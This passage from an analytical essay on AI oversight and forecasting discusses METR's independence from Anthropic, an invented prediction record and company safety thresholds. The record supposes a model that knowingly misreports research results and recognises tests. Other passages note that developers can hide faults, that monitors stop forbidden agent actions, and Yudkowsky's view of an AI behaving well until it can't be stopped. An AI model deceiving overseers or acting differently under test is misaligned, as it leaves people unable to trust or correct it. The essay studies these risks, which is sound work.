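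Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

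METR can partly answer the complaint about independence, since it took no payment for the November assessment, although Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free use of its models. On staffing, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The complaint about authority is hard to answer. METR itself once published a clarification that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Its work at Anthropic is a useful source of information, but someone else, such as a regulator, would have to make the company act on it.

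Access agreed before an incident is also more reliable than access negotiated afterward, when a company has the most to hide. In July, METR outlined what outsiders should find out after an AI has acted against people's intentions and what access they would need, and companies could agree to those terms now.

### One record worked through

The invented record below combines all of this. It concerns a disagreement among alignment researchers about AI work that people cannot easily check. Optimists expect current training methods to keep working on more capable models, while pessimists expect models to start producing work that only looks good.

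| Entry | What both sides sign |
|---|---|
| Prediction | In more than 5% of 200 hard research tasks, the company's most capable model knowingly gives a false account of its results |
| Method | Outside evaluators know the answers and mix the tasks into the company's ordinary work, so that the model has less chance of recognising a test |
| Condition | The model can solve at least half the tasks; if not, the evaluators wait for the next model |
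| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Probabilities | Optimists 15%, pessimists 60% |
| Scorers | One chosen by each side, and a third chosen by those two; the majority decides each case and publishes the count |
| If the prediction comes true | The company uses the model only for work that people check, and puts no more capable model to work until one passes the test with new tasks |
| If it does not | The company may let the model do this kind of work unsupervised, and repeats the test on its next model |

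The likelihood ratio determines the size of the update. If the prediction comes true, the odds shift towards the pessimists by a factor of 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. If it does not, they shift towards the optimists by a factor of 0.85 / 0.40, or about 2.1.

| Confidence in the optimists' view beforehand | If the prediction comes true | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | 20% | 68% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% |

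Convinced optimists and pessimists would keep their views after a result that went against them, but they do not need to agree about the future to carry out the response they signed. The record also gives some protection against overcorrection, because it commits them to loosening a restriction after a good result as well as tightening it after a bad one.

Scorers may fail to recognise a deliberate falsehood, which matters mainly when they find few. If they miss a real problem 30% of the time and never report one that isn't there, the chance of a bad result drops to 10.5% on the optimists' view and 42% on the pessimists'. A bad result still favours the pessimists' view by a factor of 4. A good result favours the optimists' view by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.1, so someone who gave that view a 50% chance should raise it only to 61%. A model whose true rate is 3% would also exceed the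 limit by chance in about 4% of such tests.

"Knowingly" is the hardest word in the record to apply. Scorers would have to infer from the model's written reasoning whether it made a mistake or lied, and the reasoning may not show which. The two sides should therefore score some practice cases together before they sign, because if they cannot agree on those, they will not agree on the result.

### What carries over from other fields

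Epidemic forecasters could run their weekly hubs because they had frequent outcomes, public data and agreed counts. Alignment researchers rarely have all three.

| Field | Do outcomes repeat? | Is scoring clear? | Is the evidence public? | Does the forecast change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Weekly | Yes, for reported cases and deaths | Mostly | Yes, if people become more careful |
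| Macroeconomics | Growth quarterly, crises rarely | Mostly, though statisticians revise the figures | Yes | Yes, if governments or central banks respond |
| Intelligence | Elections often, surprise attacks rarely | Only if analysts give probabilities and deadlines | Seldom | Yes for warnings, hardly for distant events |
| AI capabilities | With each new model | Yes for standard tests, less so for research | For released models | Somewhat, if companies train for the test |
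| Misaligned AI | Small incidents often, a catastrophe perhaps once | Often disputed | Companies hold most of it | Yes, if developers train the fault away or hide it |

Hubs would therefore suit small incidents better than rare disasters. For example, forecasters could predict how many times per million tasks a company's monitoring system will stop an agent from doing something forbidden. The company would have to publish the count and keep the monitoring unchanged, because a better monitor would catch more and make a safer model look worse. Intelligence tournaments are one way to find people who are good at such forecasts, though a good record on monthly incident counts may be little evidence of how well they judge superhuman AI.

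The last column is the most troublesome. If researchers predict that a model will deceive its users, the developers retrain it and no deception appears, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the retraining worked. Economists cannot rerun the 2008 financial crisis, but AI researchers can keep a copy of the model as it was when they made the forecast, give it the same task a thousand times and change one condition at a time. The forecast does not change the copy. However, researchers can learn little from it about a much more capable successor, which is what they most want to know about.

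### Rewritten thresholds, unscored questions and first catastrophes

Companies write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's present policy took effect only four months before the company met its threshold for accelerated research. Some rewriting is necessary, because tests stop being useful and researchers learn what they should have measured. Evaluators can limit abuse by reporting each result under both the old and new wording for a year after any change, so that a company cannot quietly move a threshold to avoid crossing it.

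People who score forecasts may neglect what they cannot score. METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test, while the debate about catastrophe is largely about what AI will do when no one can check it. Adding scorable questions would not necessarily help. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants looked for questions that would change their minds, and one of the best still left about 95% of the gap. Researchers can at least record what they think no available test would reveal. If a pessimist writes that good behaviour before 2030 would hardly reassure her, officials will know that waiting for more of it will not settle her dispute with the optimists. She also cannot consistently cite minor bad behaviour as strong support, because by the consistency rule a result can move her a lot only if she thought it unlikely.

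A harder objection is that learning from failure requires surviving it. A company that promises to stop after its first serious incident is assuming the damage will be repairable. It can act on smaller incidents instead. If there were ten minor incidents for every catastrophic one, arriving in random order, the chance that the catastrophe came first would be one in 11. Yudkowsky would reject that calculation because he expects a capable enough AI to behave well until it can no longer be stopped, without causing minor incidents first.

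He thinks a useful trigger has to depend on what an AI can do rather than how it has behaved. Developers would stop at a chosen level of ability until they had evidence that going further was safe. They would sometimes hold back a harmless model, and evaluators would have to measure abilities that are becoming harder to measure.

People who disagree about the danger might still accept such a rule. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a pause, a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. The sceptics in the 2023 study, who put the risk at 0.12%, should support any pause that removed at least a twelfth of it, and the concerned group, who put it at 20%, should support one that removed a two-thousandth. They would still have to agree on the figure of 10,000, and on whether a pause at one company lowers the risk at all if its rivals continue.
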